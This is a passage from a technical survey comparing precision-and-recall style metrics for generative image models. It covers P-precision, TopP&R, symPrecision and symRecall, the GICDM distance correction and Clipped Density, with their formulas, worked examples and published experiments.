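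In the first of two further tests, both on images, Park and Kim used neighbour distances to split ImageNet photographs and the output of ADM, a diffusion model, into ordinary images and outliers. Replacing 5% of the ordinary real images with outliers increased improved precision by about 0.2 and P-precision by about 0.05. When they added generated outliers, P-recall changed less than improved recall, and Coverage changed even less.

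The second, harsher test used DeepInversion, a method that reconstructs images from the internal statistics of a trained classifier. Its CIFAR-10 images are distorted and often unrecognizable. Park and Kim used these images as the generated set and also planted a few of them in the real set. Planting one image raised improved precision by about 0.9. With five, the increase in Density was also large, and it eventually exceeded that of improved precision. Both scores dropped suddenly once the number of planted images exceeded k, probably because each planted image then had k others like it nearby, which shrank its ball. P-precision rose slowly and linearly with the number of planted images.

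### Tests of fidelity and diversity

Park and Kim tested whether the scores could move in opposite directions by keeping the generator centred on the real data and increasing its variance from 0.2 to 1.5 times the real variance. Fidelity should fall and diversity should rise. P-precision and P-recall followed this pattern, as did improved precision and recall. Coverage stayed at about 1 while the generator was narrower than the real data, then dropped to 0 when the generator became wider.

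They ran a similar test on ADM with classifier guidance, which uses a classifier's gradients to steer each image towards clear examples of its class. Stronger guidance usually improves the images and reduces their variety. Both precision-recall pairs showed this trade-off over guidance strengths from 0.5 to 10, while Density and Coverage showed no clear pattern. The scores for ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels give one example:

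| | P-precision | P-recall | Improved precision | Improved recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| ADM with guidance | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.96 |

The new pair gives the same diagnosis here as the old one. Its advantage in these experiments is mainly its resistance to outliers.

Park and Kim also checked whether the scores of single images match human perception. From StyleGAN faces and CIFAR-10 images generated by BigGAN, they selected those with the largest differences between s(Y) and the image's Density score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Participants compared images for which s(Y) was higher with images for which Density was higher, and preferred the former 82.6% of the time. This is good evidence that Density can give high scores to distorted images, but weaker evidence about how well s(Y) ranks ordinary ones, because the test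 used only the extremes.

Finally, they combined each pair into an F₁-score, the harmonic mean of fidelity and diversity, and compared it with FID. In six comparisons of trained generators, the model with the best FID also had the highest F₁-score every time for P-precision and P-recall, four times for improved precision and recall, and once for Density and Coverage. Some of the margins were tiny, such as 0.637 against 0.634 for two versions of StyleGAN3 on animal faces. Agreement with FID is also a weak test of these measures, because they are meant to provide information that FID does not.

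### What a perfect generator scores

Unlike Density and Coverage, P-precision has no fixed expected value when the real and generated distributions are identical. The value is easy to work out if the data are spread evenly and edges are ignored. Let m be the average number of real samples within R of a generated one. Averaged over a ball in D dimensions, the tent has height 1/(D + 1), so the expected score is

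1 − e^(−m/(D + 1)).

On a line, the fourth-nearest neighbour is on average two sample spacings away, so R is 2.4 spacings and m is 4.8. The expected score is 1 − e^(−2.4), or 0.91. The same calculation with the default settings gives:

| Dimensions | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected P-precision of a perfect generator | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.87 | over 0.99 |

The sample size cancels out, so collecting more data does not bring the score closer to 1 while k stays fixed. Park and Kim found that both scores were stable for identical Gaussians, with little bias even in small samples. But they measured bias against each measure's own average score at 50,000 samples, so the test shows that the scores stabilize at small sample sizes, not that they are close to 1.

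Uneven data also lower the score, because samples far from the centre have few real samples within R and so lose credit, as they do with improved precision. Salvy and colleagues got a P-precision of 0.925 for two identical Gaussians in 32 dimensions, where evenly spread data would give almost exactly 1. Räisä and colleagues also found that P-precision and P-recall often moved in the right direction but failed most of their checks on end points.

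### One radius for every region

Unlike the radii of nearest-neighbour balls, the shared radius R does not adapt to local density. Suppose half of the real data are spaced 1 unit apart on one stretch of a line, and the other half are spaced 10 units apart on a distant stretch. The average fourth-neighbour distance is 2 on the dense stretch and 20 on the sparse one. The overall average is 11, so R is 1.2 × 11 = 13.2.

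A perfect generator then scores almost 1 on the dense stretch but only 0.73 on the sparse one. A bad sample 6.6 spacings beyond the end of the dense stretch has an expected score of 0.81, even though its distance from the data is more than three times the usual neighbour distance. A rare but genuine kind of sample can therefore score lower than a flawed version of a common one.

The effect may partly explain why P-precision is hard to compare across data sets. On ImageNet, with its thousand classes, ADM without guidance has a P-precision of 0.54, below its improved precision of 0.68. On bedroom photographs, P-precision is higher, at 0.84 compared with 0.66 for improved precision. The average error of P-recall also varied in *CADMA*'s tests, from 0.08 on CIFAR-10 to between 0.26 and 0.28 on Gaussian mixtures.

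Changing a large share of the data also changes R for every point. Salvy and colleagues replaced equal shares of the real and generated photographs with noise images, which should not change the scores because the two sets still match. But P-precision and P-recall drifted, probably because the noise images changed the average neighbour distance.

### Small shifts near a perfect match

When Salvy and colleagues moved one 32-dimensional Gaussian away from another, P-precision hardly changed at first. The way the formula combines many small probabilities can explain this.

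In Park and Kim's 64-dimensional test, the factor of 1.2 in R has a surprisingly large effect. About four real samples lie within the average fourth-neighbour distance of a typical generated sample, but nearly a tenth of all 10,000 lie within 1.2 times that distance. Most of these are close to the limit, so each one's ball has only about a 4% chance of containing the generated sample. But with several hundred such balls, the generated sample almost certainly falls in at least one, and the score is practically 1.

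A typical generated sample has so many real samples within reach that the generator can move far before that sample's score drops much. If the generator shifts by 0.5 on every axis, the best possible classifier could tell real samples from generated ones about 98% of the time, yet a typical generated sample would still have more than 100 real samples within reach and score above 0.9. The average score falls sooner, because samples farther from the centre have fewer real samples within reach. Nearly equal P-precision scores for two good generators are therefore not evidence that they are equally close to the real data.

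### Memory

The formula uses only distances, but Park and Kim's code stores four complete tables of them. With 50,000 samples per set, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Salvy and colleagues tried this on face images, using a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The program had filled 73 GB and stopped when it requested another 24 GB.

They rewrote the calculation to search for the samples within R of each point without storing every distance. Memory use then grows in proportion to the number of samples instead of its square. On 10,000 samples per set, the new code reproduced the original scores to four decimal places. On the 50,000 face images, computing P-precision, P-recall and six other scores took about 25 minutes.

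## Density kernels with a topological threshold: TopP&R

P-precision keeps every real sample but limits how far its influence reaches. *TopP&R* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2023) removes doubtful samples instead. It estimates how densely the samples lie around each point and how much of that density could arise by chance, then keeps as support only the region where the density is higher. It scores fidelity with TopP and diversity with TopR, short for topological precision and recall. Stray noise should have little effect on these scores, but the filter can also discard bad output and rare kinds of real data.

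### From embeddings to a support

The method takes n real embeddings X₁, …, X_n and m generated embeddings Y₁, …, Y_m:

1. Multiply every embedding by the same random matrix, which reduces it to 32 dimensions.
2. Estimate the density of each set with a kernel.
3. Use the bootstrap to find how far each estimate could be off.
4. Keep the region where the estimated density exceeds that margin.
5. Count how many of the remaining samples from one set lie in the other set's region.

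The projection in step 1 makes density estimation more practical and roughly preserves distances. With a Gaussian random matrix and 32 dimensions, a squared distance typically changes by about a quarter. Different matrices give slightly different scores, so Kim and colleagues fix the random seed in their software package. Projection can also hide errors, because a generated sample outside the real support can land inside it, while one already inside stays there. Projection can therefore raise ideal precision and recall but cannot lower them.

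A kernel density estimate puts a small bump, the kernel K, on every sample and adds the bumps up. In d dimensions,

p̂(x) = (1/(nh^d)) Σ_i K((x − X_i)/h).

The bandwidth h sets the width of the bumps. If it is too small, the estimate is a set of isolated spikes, and if it is too large, separate modes merge. The same formula applied to the generated samples gives q̂.

The bootstrap simulates collecting a new data set by drawing n samples from the existing one with replacement, so some samples appear several times and others not at all. Kim and colleagues do this 10 times, recompute the density each time, and record its largest difference from p̂ at any point. They set the margin c_X to the second-largest of these 10 differences, so that only 10% of them exceed it.

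The range from p̂ − c_X to p̂ + c_X is a confidence band. About 90% of the time, it should contain the whole of the true density as smoothed by the kernel. Where p̂ is greater than c_X, even the lower edge of the band is above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the samples there. The region where a function exceeds a given level is called a superlevel set, and the superlevel set of p̂ at c_X is the estimated real support. The generated support is the region where q̂ exceeds its own margin, c_Y. The scores are

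TopP = Σ_j 1[p̂(Y_j) > c_X and q̂(Y_j) > c_Y] / Σ_j 1[q̂(Y_j) > c_Y]

TopR = Σ_i 1[q̂(X_i) > c_Y and p̂(X_i) > c_X] / Σ_i 1[p̂(X_i) > c_X].

Both range from 0 to 1. Improved precision divides by the total number of generated samples, whereas TopP divides by only the number of generated samples that pass the filter for the generated set.

The ten points on a line show the effect of that denominator. Suppose a flat kernel counts the samples within 2.5 of a point, and the threshold requires at least two. The real points 0, 1, 2 and 3 pass, the outlier at 10 does not, and the real support runs from −1.5 to 4.5. The generated points 0.4, 1.6, 6 and 8.5 pass, but 12 does not. Two of those four lie in the real support, so TopP is 2/4. The generated support contains three of the four remaining real points, so TopR is 3/4. Judged by eye, fidelity was about 2/5, and TopP is higher only because the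 filter removed the bad sample at 12. Five points are too few for this method, since a proper 90% band would require at least three samples within 2.5, and no generated point would pass.

### What is topological about it

Topology deals with features that survive stretching, such as the number of separate pieces or holes in a shape. Persistent homology finds such features in a density by starting at its highest peak and gradually lowering the level. As the superlevel set grows, new pieces appear at lower peaks, pieces merge, and holes form and fill in. The method records the levels at which each feature appears and disappears, and the difference between them is the feature's persistence.

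The confidence band separates significant features from those that may be noise. If the estimated density is wrong by at most c everywhere, the levels at which a feature appears and disappears can each be wrong by at most c. A feature with persistence above 2c must therefore also exist in the smoothed true density, while one with lower persistence may be noise.

The formulas for scoring a generator use only the densities and the two margins, so Kim and colleagues do not need to compute any of these features. Persistent homology justifies treating what rises above the band as structure and the rest as noise. It also offers one way to choose the bandwidth, which is to pick the value at which the most structure stands out from the band. In all of their experiments, however, they used a balloon estimator, which takes less computation and sets the bandwidth from distances to nearest neighbours.

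### Consistency under noise

By the paper's main theorem, even when noise has replaced some of the samples, TopP and TopR approach, as the sets grow, the precision and recall computed from the clean samples and the true supports. The bandwidth must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that each kernel covers more and more samples. The theorem allows noise to replace at most about √n of n samples, which is 100 out of 10,000 or 1,000 out of a million.

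To see where this limit comes from, suppose the kernel is highest at its centre. Each sample then adds at most K(0)/(nh^d) to the density at any point, so replacing a share ρ of the samples changes the density by at most ρK(0)/h^d, wherever the replacements lie. At a fixed bandwidth, the margin shrinks like 1/√n. If ρ shrinks more slowly than that, the density of corrupted samples gathered in one place will eventually exceed the threshold, and they will count as real structure.

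Improved precision has no comparable protection, since one outlier can enlarge its support at any sample size. But Sykes and colleagues point out that the theorem covers only the two ends of the precision-recall curve and gives meaningful results only under the strong assumption that the distributions have no tails. Gaussians have tails, so the guarantee does not cover the Gaussian data on which Kim and colleagues tested the method.

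The theorem also guarantees little at ordinary sample sizes. In 32 dimensions, halving the bandwidth shrinks the volume under each kernel by a factor of 2³², so keeping the same number of samples in that volume takes about 4 billion times as many samples overall. No evaluator can collect enough samples to shrink the bandwidth very far, so the case for using TopP&R in practice rests on experiments.

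### Noise, missing modes and rankings

Kim and colleagues tested two kinds of noise. Scatter noise, which corrupted files might cause, replaces samples with random points spread over the space. Swap noise exchanges some real samples with generated ones, and is harder to handle because the misplaced samples lie close together. TopP and TopR stayed stable with up to 15% of either kind. That is far more than the theorem allows, since 1/√n is 1% for 10,000 samples.

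They also repeated the shifted-Gaussian test with outliers, and both scores followed the shift. The result held only partly when Salvy and colleagues ran a 32-dimensional version with one outlier in each set. TopP behaved as it should, but TopR fell differently depending on the direction of the shift.

The mode-dropping test used data with seven equally common Gaussian modes, and the generator gradually lost six of them. A diversity score should fall from 1 to 1/7, or about 0.14, while fidelity stays at 1. Kim and colleagues dropped the modes both sequentially and simultaneously, and in both versions TopR fell while TopP stayed close to 1. TopR can detect thinning before a mode disappears, because the mode's edges drop below the threshold before its centre does. In *CADMA*'s independent test, which also thinned out six of seven Gaussian modes, TopR differed from the correct value by 0.12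 on average, compared with 0.20 for Coverage.

The team then ranked six GANs trained on CIFAR-10, using three different encoders and the F₁-score of each pair. For each measure, they counted the positions at which the rankings from two encoders differed. The average was 1.3 of the six positions for TopP&R, 2.7 for improved precision and recall, and 3.0 for Density and Coverage. A ranking is more credible if it holds when the encoder changes, but the sample is small. Three encoders give only three comparisons, so the averages come from totals of 4, 8 and 9 mismatched positions. Kim and colleagues also argue for TopP&R on the grounds that its rankings resemble those of FID, but this argument is as weak here as it was for P-precision.

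A combined score can also hide a weak component. When Salvy and colleagues scored published generators on ImageNet and on the face photographs of FFHQ, TopP varied little across them, while TopR varied a lot. Nobody knows the correct scores for these generators, so the narrow range does not prove TopP is wrong, but it makes TopP less useful for telling the generators apart.

### What the filter throws away

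Removing generated samples before scoring fidelity is the most questionable step. Kim and colleagues argue that a generator may produce a few "unfortunate outliers" that do not represent its normal output. That is reasonable for a handful of samples, but if a tenth of the output is broken in many different ways, the broken samples may be too thinly spread to pass the filter. TopP then excludes them from both its numerator and its denominator, so it can be 1 although ideal precision is 0.9. If that tenth instead repeats one mistake, the bad samples lie close together, pass the filter and lower TopP.

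How often this happens depends on the bandwidth, which determines what counts as thinly spread. Salvy and colleagues replaced a growing share of generated samples with bad ones, which should lower fidelity linearly. TopP was far from linear on CIFAR-10, but it fell linearly on 32-dimensional Gaussians. The bad samples in the Gaussian test were widely scattered, so the filter evidently does not remove every scattered sample.

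Rare real data face a similar risk, because one threshold applies everywhere and the densest places largely determine it. Suppose a flat kernel has 100 samples within reach in the densest places. The count there varies by about 10 between bootstrap draws, and the largest deviation over many such places is roughly 30, which sets the threshold. A region with 25 samples within reach then falls below it, although 25 samples in one place are unlikely to be there by chance. More data would help, because with four times as many samples and the same bandwidth, the threshold rises to only about 60 while the rare region has 100 samples within reach. Nearest-neighbour balls do not have this problem, since each radius depends on the local spacing.

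The swap test supports the same conclusion. Its real and generated distributions hardly overlapped, so both scores should have been close to 0. With 15% of the samples exchanged, the scores could stay low only if the threshold removed most of the misplaced samples. But the filter uses only density, so it would also have removed most of a genuine second mode in the real data with the same size, shape and location.

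Kim and colleagues examined this risk with data that included rare classes. The filter kept 59% of the rare samples. When the generator left out the rare classes, TopR fell by 9 percentage points, about four fifths of the ideal drop of 11.3. This is reassuring for classes of that size, but a rarer class could fall below the threshold entirely, and the score would then not change if the generator left it out.

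Scoring groups separately reduces the danger for groups that an evaluator can identify in advance. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) uses TopP&R to compare how well diffusion models trained on FFHQ generate men and women. It scores each group using 20,000 generated images and 20,000 real images, so a smaller group does not have to pass a threshold set by a larger one. Rare kinds of face within each group can still fall below the threshold.

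### Running time

Each score requires density estimates for the real and generated sets and for all of their bootstrap draws. Räisä and colleagues (2025) ran the original code on an M1 MacBook Air with 1,000 real and 1,000 generated samples from two-dimensional Gaussians, and it had produced no result after 30 minutes. Improved precision, improved recall, Density and Coverage together took less than 0.1 seconds. The team left TopP&R out of its benchmark.

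Other reports are much more favourable. Kim and colleagues report 1 minute 58 seconds for 10,000 samples, against 1 minute 43 seconds for improved precision and recall, although they mention 3 to 4 minutes elsewhere in the paper. Salvy and colleagues also used the original code, on a machine with an H100 graphics processor. They needed 8 minutes to compute TopP&R and all the other measures in their comparison on 25,000 samples in 32 dimensions. The laptop failure therefore does not show that the method is too slow in general, and its cause is unknown. It makes sense to time the code on a small set before planning a large comparison.

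## High dimensions: symmetric precision and recall, and correcting for hubs

Most of the measures so far try to limit the influence of outliers, but in high dimensions, nearest-neighbour measures have a problem even without outliers. A generated sample slightly too close to the centre of the real data can count as realistic, while one slightly too far out counts as completely unrealistic. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed analysed this problem in *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* and proposed scores that treat the two errors alike. A later method, GICDM, corrects the distances themselves.

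### Slightly too small or slightly too large

Suppose the real data lie evenly on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and the generated samples on the surface of a sphere with the same centre and a radius of either 0.9 or 1.1. The surfaces don't touch, so ideal precision and recall are both 0. In two dimensions, where the spheres are circles, the improved precision and recall metrics are close to 0 for either radius.

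In high dimensions, the smaller sphere gets a precision of about 1 and a recall of about 0, and the larger sphere gets the reverse. Although both generators miss the real data by the same distance, an evaluator would conclude that the first makes realistic samples with little variety and the second makes varied but unrealistic ones.

This happens for the same reason that hubs form in Gaussian data. Random directions are almost at right angles, so the squared distance between two samples is about the sum of their squared distances from the centre. For two real samples, that sum is 1² + 1² = 2. For a real sample and a generated one, it is 1² + 0.9² = 1.81 if the generated sample is on the smaller sphere and 1² + 1.1² = 2.21 if it is on the larger one. A real sample is therefore usually closer to the samples on the smaller sphere than to other real samples.

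A sample's nearest neighbours are only a little closer than this. With 10,000 real samples in 1,000 dimensions and k = 5, the squared radius of a real ball is about 1.79. A rough calculation gives:

| Generated sample's distance from the centre | Expected number of real balls containing it | Chance of being in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 0.9 | about 3,700 | 100% |
| 1 | 5 | 99% |
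| 1.1 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |

Even a generator that always produced the centre of the sphere would have a precision of 1. Recall behaves the opposite way because its balls are centred on the generated samples.

Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed state two limits for real data on a sphere as the number of dimensions grows. Precision tends to 1 if the generator spreads its samples over the space inside the sphere, and to 0 if it spreads them over a region outside it. Both results require the number of real samples to grow more slowly than exponentially with the dimension.

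However, the printed proofs contradict each other. For a sphere of radius 1, the first treats it as almost certain that some real sample is at least √2 away from all the others, and the second that no two real samples are more than √2 apart. About half of all pairs are more than √2 apart, so with many samples neither event is likely. The distance argument above still gives both limits if the real samples are evenly spread and the generated ones stay a fixed percentage inside or outside the sphere.

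In the paper's experiments, using more samples reduced the asymmetry in 16 dimensions but made almost no difference above 64. Changing k did not remove the asymmetry either.

### Other shapes and real images

The asymmetry also appeared with cubes and with Gaussians, whose samples lie close to a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. To look for it in real data, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed used VGG-16 embeddings of CelebA faces and CIFAR-10 photographs. They treated test images as the real set and altered training images as the generator's output.

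In the first experiment, every training embedding was moved towards or away from the average embedding, by up to half its distance from that average. Precision was much higher after a contraction than after an equal expansion, and recall showed the opposite pattern.

Next they changed the contrast of the images themselves. Washed-out images with 40% of the normal contrast had higher precision than unaltered ones. Overexposed images with twice the normal contrast had higher recall than the washed-out ones. A randomly initialised encoder gave similar results.

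The precision result is clearly wrong, since nobody would call the washed-out photographs more realistic than the originals. The recall result is less clearly wrong because, although Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed consider the washed-out and overexposed sets equally diverse, lowering the contrast removes some visible differences between images.

### Taking the smaller of two scores

The direction of the asymmetry depends on which samples carry the balls. On the smaller sphere, the squared distance between two generated samples is about 1.62, so their balls are too small to reach the real samples at 1.81. On the larger sphere it is about 2.42, and the balls reach many of the real samples at 2.21. Counting with generated balls instead of real ones therefore reverses the error. This leads to three definitions:

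- Complementary precision is the share of generated samples whose own ball contains at least one real sample.
- symPrecision is the smaller of improved precision and complementary precision.
- symRecall is the smaller of improved recall and Coverage.

Complementary precision is Precision Cover with only one real sample required per ball. Recall needs no new counterpart, because Coverage already puts the balls around the real samples. One score in each pair is close to 0 whether the generated sphere is too small or too large, so symPrecision and symRecall are also close to 0.

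In the ten-point example with k = 1, improved precision is 5/5. Complementary precision is 4/5 because every generated ball contains a real point except the ball around 6, which runs from 3.5 to 8.5. symPrecision is the smaller of the two, 4/5. Improved recall and Coverage are both 4/5, so symRecall is too. Taking the minimum removes the credit for the point at 6, but the points at 8.5 and 12 still count as good because their balls contain the outlier at 10.

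The new scores were roughly symmetric in all of the paper's tests. Both scores stayed below 0.5 when contrast was strongly reduced or strongly increased. Some asymmetry remained, perhaps because VGG-16 does not respond equally to more and less contrast.

Räisä and colleagues later ran an independent sphere test in 2, 8 and 128 dimensions, with generated radii from 0.1 to 1.9 times the real one. A measure had to peak near 1 when the radii matched and fall close to 0 at both extremes. Of the measures tested, only symPrecision and symRecall met all the requirements.

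### What the minimum gives up

Like Precision Cover, symPrecision can fall when a generator loses only diversity, because the generated samples crowd together and their balls shrink. If all the output comes from one of ten equally common, well-separated classes, only about 38% of the balls should contain a real sample at k = 5, even if every generated sample is perfect. symPrecision dropped in Salvy and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test and failed both of Räisä and colleagues' mode-dropping tests.

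As a result, the two scores may no longer separate the two failures. For faces from a latent diffusion model, which generates images in a compressed form before decoding them, Salvy and colleagues report:

| | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Improved precision and recall | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| symPrecision and symRecall | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The first pair suggests that the main problem is diversity, while the second suggests that fidelity is at least as bad. The low symPrecision alone doesn't show whether the faces are unrealistic or are realistic but too similar. Across the generators that Salvy and colleagues compared, symPrecision and symRecall also tended to rise and fall together.

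Taking the minimum cannot raise a score, so a perfect generator still scores well below 1 on many distributions. For two identical Gaussians in 32 dimensions, symPrecision was 0.77 and symRecall was 0.78, the same values as improved precision and recall.

Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed argue that the minimum also protects against outliers. An outlier can only inflate improved precision or recall, and the minimum is then the other score in the pair. This only limits the inflation, because the minimum can still rise up to that other score. When Salvy and colleagues shifted a Gaussian towards or away from an outlier, both symPrecision and symRecall depended on the direction of the shift.

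The method also fails on the problem it was designed to solve if the data have two modes. Suppose half of the real data lie on one sphere and half on another far away. A generator makes the first sphere 10% too small and the second 10% too large. Improved precision accepts the samples on the first sphere, and complementary precision accepts those on the second. Both scores are about 1/2, so symPrecision is about 1/2 when it should be 0.

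In *GICDM*, Salvy and colleagues tested a similar case with a 60/40 mixture of two spheres and a generator that had the radii and the proportions swapped. All the standard measures they tried, including symPrecision and symRecall, gave scores above 0 in high dimensions.

### Where hubs come from

Real samples spread evenly over a sphere contain no hubs, because none of them is more central than the others. But a generated sample slightly inside the sphere is a hub relative to them. It lies in the balls around thousands of real samples, while a sample from the real distribution would lie in about five.

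In a Gaussian, by contrast, the real samples slightly closer to the centre become hubs, which is why improved precision is low when the real and generated distributions are the same Gaussian. As the dimension grows, differences in centrality shrink relative to the average distance. But the distances between samples also become nearly equal, so a slight difference in centrality is still enough to determine which samples are neighbours.

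Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, and neither does removing the most central samples, because the next most central ones become hubs. Following earlier work, Salvy and colleagues attribute hubs to uneven density. A sample's nearest neighbours tend to lie in the direction where the data are denser, so samples in dense regions are among the nearest neighbours of more samples. Edges have a similar effect, because a sample near an edge can only have neighbours on the inner side. In high dimensions, almost every sample in a solid shape such as a cube is near an edge.

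Hubs are common in the embeddings that evaluators use. Salvy and colleagues measured them in four image collections with four encoders, and in a music collection with an audio encoder. Between 9% and 31% of the samples were antihubs, meaning they were not among the five nearest neighbours of any other sample. Without hubs, the share would be below 1%. The 1% of samples that appeared most often as neighbours did so 4 to 17 times as often as the average sample, compared with about twice as often when there are no hubs. One bedroom photograph was among the five nearest neighbours of 62 others, many of which did not look much like it.

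### Rescaling the distances

GICDM stands for Generative Iterative Contextual Dissimilarity Measure. It builds on ICDM, a method from image search that lengthens distances around samples in dense regions and shortens them around samples in sparse ones. For each real sample i, let μ_i be the average distance to its K nearest real neighbours, and let μ̄ be the average of all the μ_i. Each round replaces the distance d_ij between real samples i and j with

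d_ij · μ̄ / √(μ_i μ_j).

Repeating this makes the μ_i more nearly equal. After ten rounds, every μ_i was within 0.17% of the average in all 16 combinations of image collection and encoder. The final distance between samples i and j is the original distance multiplied by δ_i δ_j, where δ_i is the product of sample i's factors from all rounds.

The real points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 show the effect with K = 1. At first, the outlier's nearest-neighbour distance is 7 times that of the other points. Each round replaces this ratio with its square root, so it falls to about 2.6, then 1.6, and reaches 1.002 after ten rounds. By then, the rescaled distance from 3 to 10 is almost the same as the distance from 3 to 2. Rescaling evens out every sparse region this way, whether it contains rare but genuine data or a corrupted file.

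Running ICDM on the pooled real and generated samples would let the generator change the distances between real samples. It would also make each generated sample's score depend on the rest of the output. GICDM therefore rescales the real set first and then adds generated samples one at a time. A generated sample Y gets the factor

δ_Y = μ̄ / (average of δ_i ‖Y − X_i‖ over its K + 1 nearest real samples),

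where μ̄ is the common average after the last round and "nearest" refers to the rescaled distances. This gives Y the same average neighbour distance as a real sample.

The formula assumes that Y comes from the real distribution, which is what the evaluator is testing. Used alone, it would shrink a bad sample's distances to the real data until they looked normal. GICDM therefore compares δ_Y with the average factor of Y's real neighbours. If the relative difference is larger than it is for 95% of real samples, Y gets a fidelity of 0 and can't cover any real sample.

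A bad sample can still pass this filter by coincidence. The centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian contains almost no samples, but at certain combinations of dimension, sample size and K, its distance to the real samples equals the usual distance between real neighbours. Changing K changes the dimensions and sample sizes at which this happens, so the method applies the filter with two values of K, one ten times the other (10 and 100 for measures with k = 5).

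The filter should also reject some good samples, about 5% of a perfect generator's output at each value of K and between 5% and 10% in total. This may explain why some measures reached only about 0.9 for identical distributions after the correction. Clipped Density, a version of Density that limits the size of the balls and the credit for each sample, avoids the problem because it divides by the score of the real data.

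### Results on synthetic tests

ICDM alone removed nearly all hubs from the real sets. Across the collections and encoders, the share of antihubs fell from an average of 20% to almost 0. ICDM did better than five other methods designed to reduce hubs and better than projecting the embeddings onto a sphere. In the test with two spheres, every measure stayed at 0 after Salvy and colleagues applied GICDM. Both parts of the filter were necessary. When they used only one value of K, improved precision still spiked at some dimensions.

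They also ran a revised version of the 30 checks that Räisä and colleagues designed. With GICDM, Clipped Density passed 23 checks instead of 18, and Clipped Coverage, the matching diversity score, passed 22 instead of 18. At least one of the passes that Clipped Density gained depends on a criterion that Salvy and colleagues had rewritten, for a 64-dimensional Gaussian generator that is narrower than the real data. The original criterion was high fidelity, because the generated samples fall where the real density is highest. Salvy and colleagues changed it to low fidelity, because hardly any real samples occur there.

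The choice between the original and revised criteria depends on what fidelity should mean. In 64 dimensions, real samples from a standard Gaussian lie at a distance of about 8 from the centre, while samples from a generator with half the standard deviation lie at about 4. The support-based definition gives an ideal precision of 1 here, and the original criterion follows it. The revised criterion fits the ordinary meaning of fidelity better, because the generated samples do not resemble typical real ones.

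### Agreement with human judgement

Salvy and colleagues tested whether the correction brings scores closer to human perception, using data that Stein and colleagues published in 2023. Volunteers had tried to tell generated images from real ones, and a higher error rate means more convincing images. The table gives the correlation between each fidelity score and the error rate, before and after GICDM. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are image encoders trained on unlabelled images.

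| Encoder and data | Clipped Density | symPrecision |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.87 → 0.97 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.61 → 0.76 |
| DINOv2, bedrooms | 0.81 → 0.80 | 0.99 → 0.98 |
| DINOv3, CIFAR-10 | 0.82 → 0.95 | 0.86 → 0.97 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | 0.67 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.82 |
| DINOv3, bedrooms | 0.94 → 0.97 | 0.94 → 0.95 |

The gains for Clipped Density are larger with DINOv3, which has more hubs. But each correlation covers only 9 to 13 generators, so the small changes could easily be due to chance. No correlation was significant on the FFHQ face photographs, and almost none were with the older encoders VGG-16 and Inception-v3.

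The correction also reversed the measured effect of guidance in a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Guidance raised Clipped Coverage from 0.64 to 0.83 without GICDM, but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.55 with GICDM. Most researchers would expect a drop, because guidance should make images more typical of their class and less varied, although nobody knows the correct values.

### When the correction makes a measure worse

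With GICDM, improved precision, Density and P-precision often agreed less with human judgement. For example, on CIFAR-10 with DINOv2, the correlation for P-precision fell from 0.98 to 0.82. Salvy and colleagues suspected outliers in the real data and tested this by removing the limit on ball size from Clipped Density. Its agreement with human judgement then fell similarly. They concluded that GICDM helps only if the measure is already robust to outliers in the real data.

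A second test gave a similar result. As noise gradually replaced good CIFAR-10 images, only Clipped Density and symPrecision fell in proportion after the correction, although other fidelity measures had done so before it. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that adding GICDM to improved precision makes it more accurate.

The correction doesn't fix symPrecision's other weakness either. The score still fell when the output lost nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Nor does the correction help when Euclidean distance hides the relevant difference. If a generator gets one column of a table badly wrong and hundreds of others right, the error hardly changes the distances between records, and rescaling those distances doesn't reveal it.

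GICDM repeats the nearest-neighbour search in each of its ten rounds. With 50,000 real and 50,000 generated samples, computing it and all the measures in the comparison took about 30 minutes on an H100 GPU.

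## Scores with a calibrated scale: Clipped Density, Clipped Coverage and one-to-one matching

Clipped Density, one of the measures that gained most from GICDM's correction, was built from Density by Salvy and colleagues, who also turned Coverage into Clipped Coverage. Both are meant to be calibrated so that a perfect generator scores 1 and replacing a share x of its output with bad samples lowers the score to 1 − x. *CADMA* gets a similar scale by pairing real and generated samples one to one. These scores are easier to interpret than Density and Coverage. But the new diversity scores also fall when a generator produces bad samples, so a low value alone doesn't show that the output lacks variety.

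### Clipped Density

Clipped Density changes Density in three ways:

1. It limits the radius of each real ball to the median radius, so R(X_i) = min(r(X_i), median of all r).
2. It counts the balls that contain each generated sample, divides by k and caps the result at 1.
3. It averages these sample scores, divides by the average that the real samples get under the same rules, and caps the ratio at 1. A real sample's own ball does not count towards its score.

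As a formula,

raw score = (1/M) Σ_j min(1, (1/k) Σ_i 1[Y_j lies in B(X_i, R(X_i))])

Clipped Density = min(1, raw score of the generated samples / raw score of the real samples).

In the ten-point example with k = 1, the median radius is 1, so the ball around the outlier at 10 shrinks from 3–17 to 9–11. The generated points 0.4 and 1.6 each lie in two balls and score 1 after the cap. The other three generated points lie in none, so the raw score is 0.4. Among the real points, 0, 1, 2 and 3 each lie in a neighbour's ball but 10 does not, so the real points score 0.8. Clipped Density is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, compared with a Density of 1.4.

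The radius limit reduces the influence of outliers, and the cap stops a few hubs from compensating for bad samples. Both also lower the score of perfect output, so the third step is necessary. The next table shows results for two CIFAR-10 generators at each step. PFGM++ is related to diffusion models, and RESFLOW uses an invertible network to turn noise into images.

| | Density | After limiting the radii | After capping sample scores | Clipped Density |
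|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFGM++ | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| RESFLOW | 2.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last step for PFGM++ implies that the real photographs themselves have a raw score of slightly less than 0.4.

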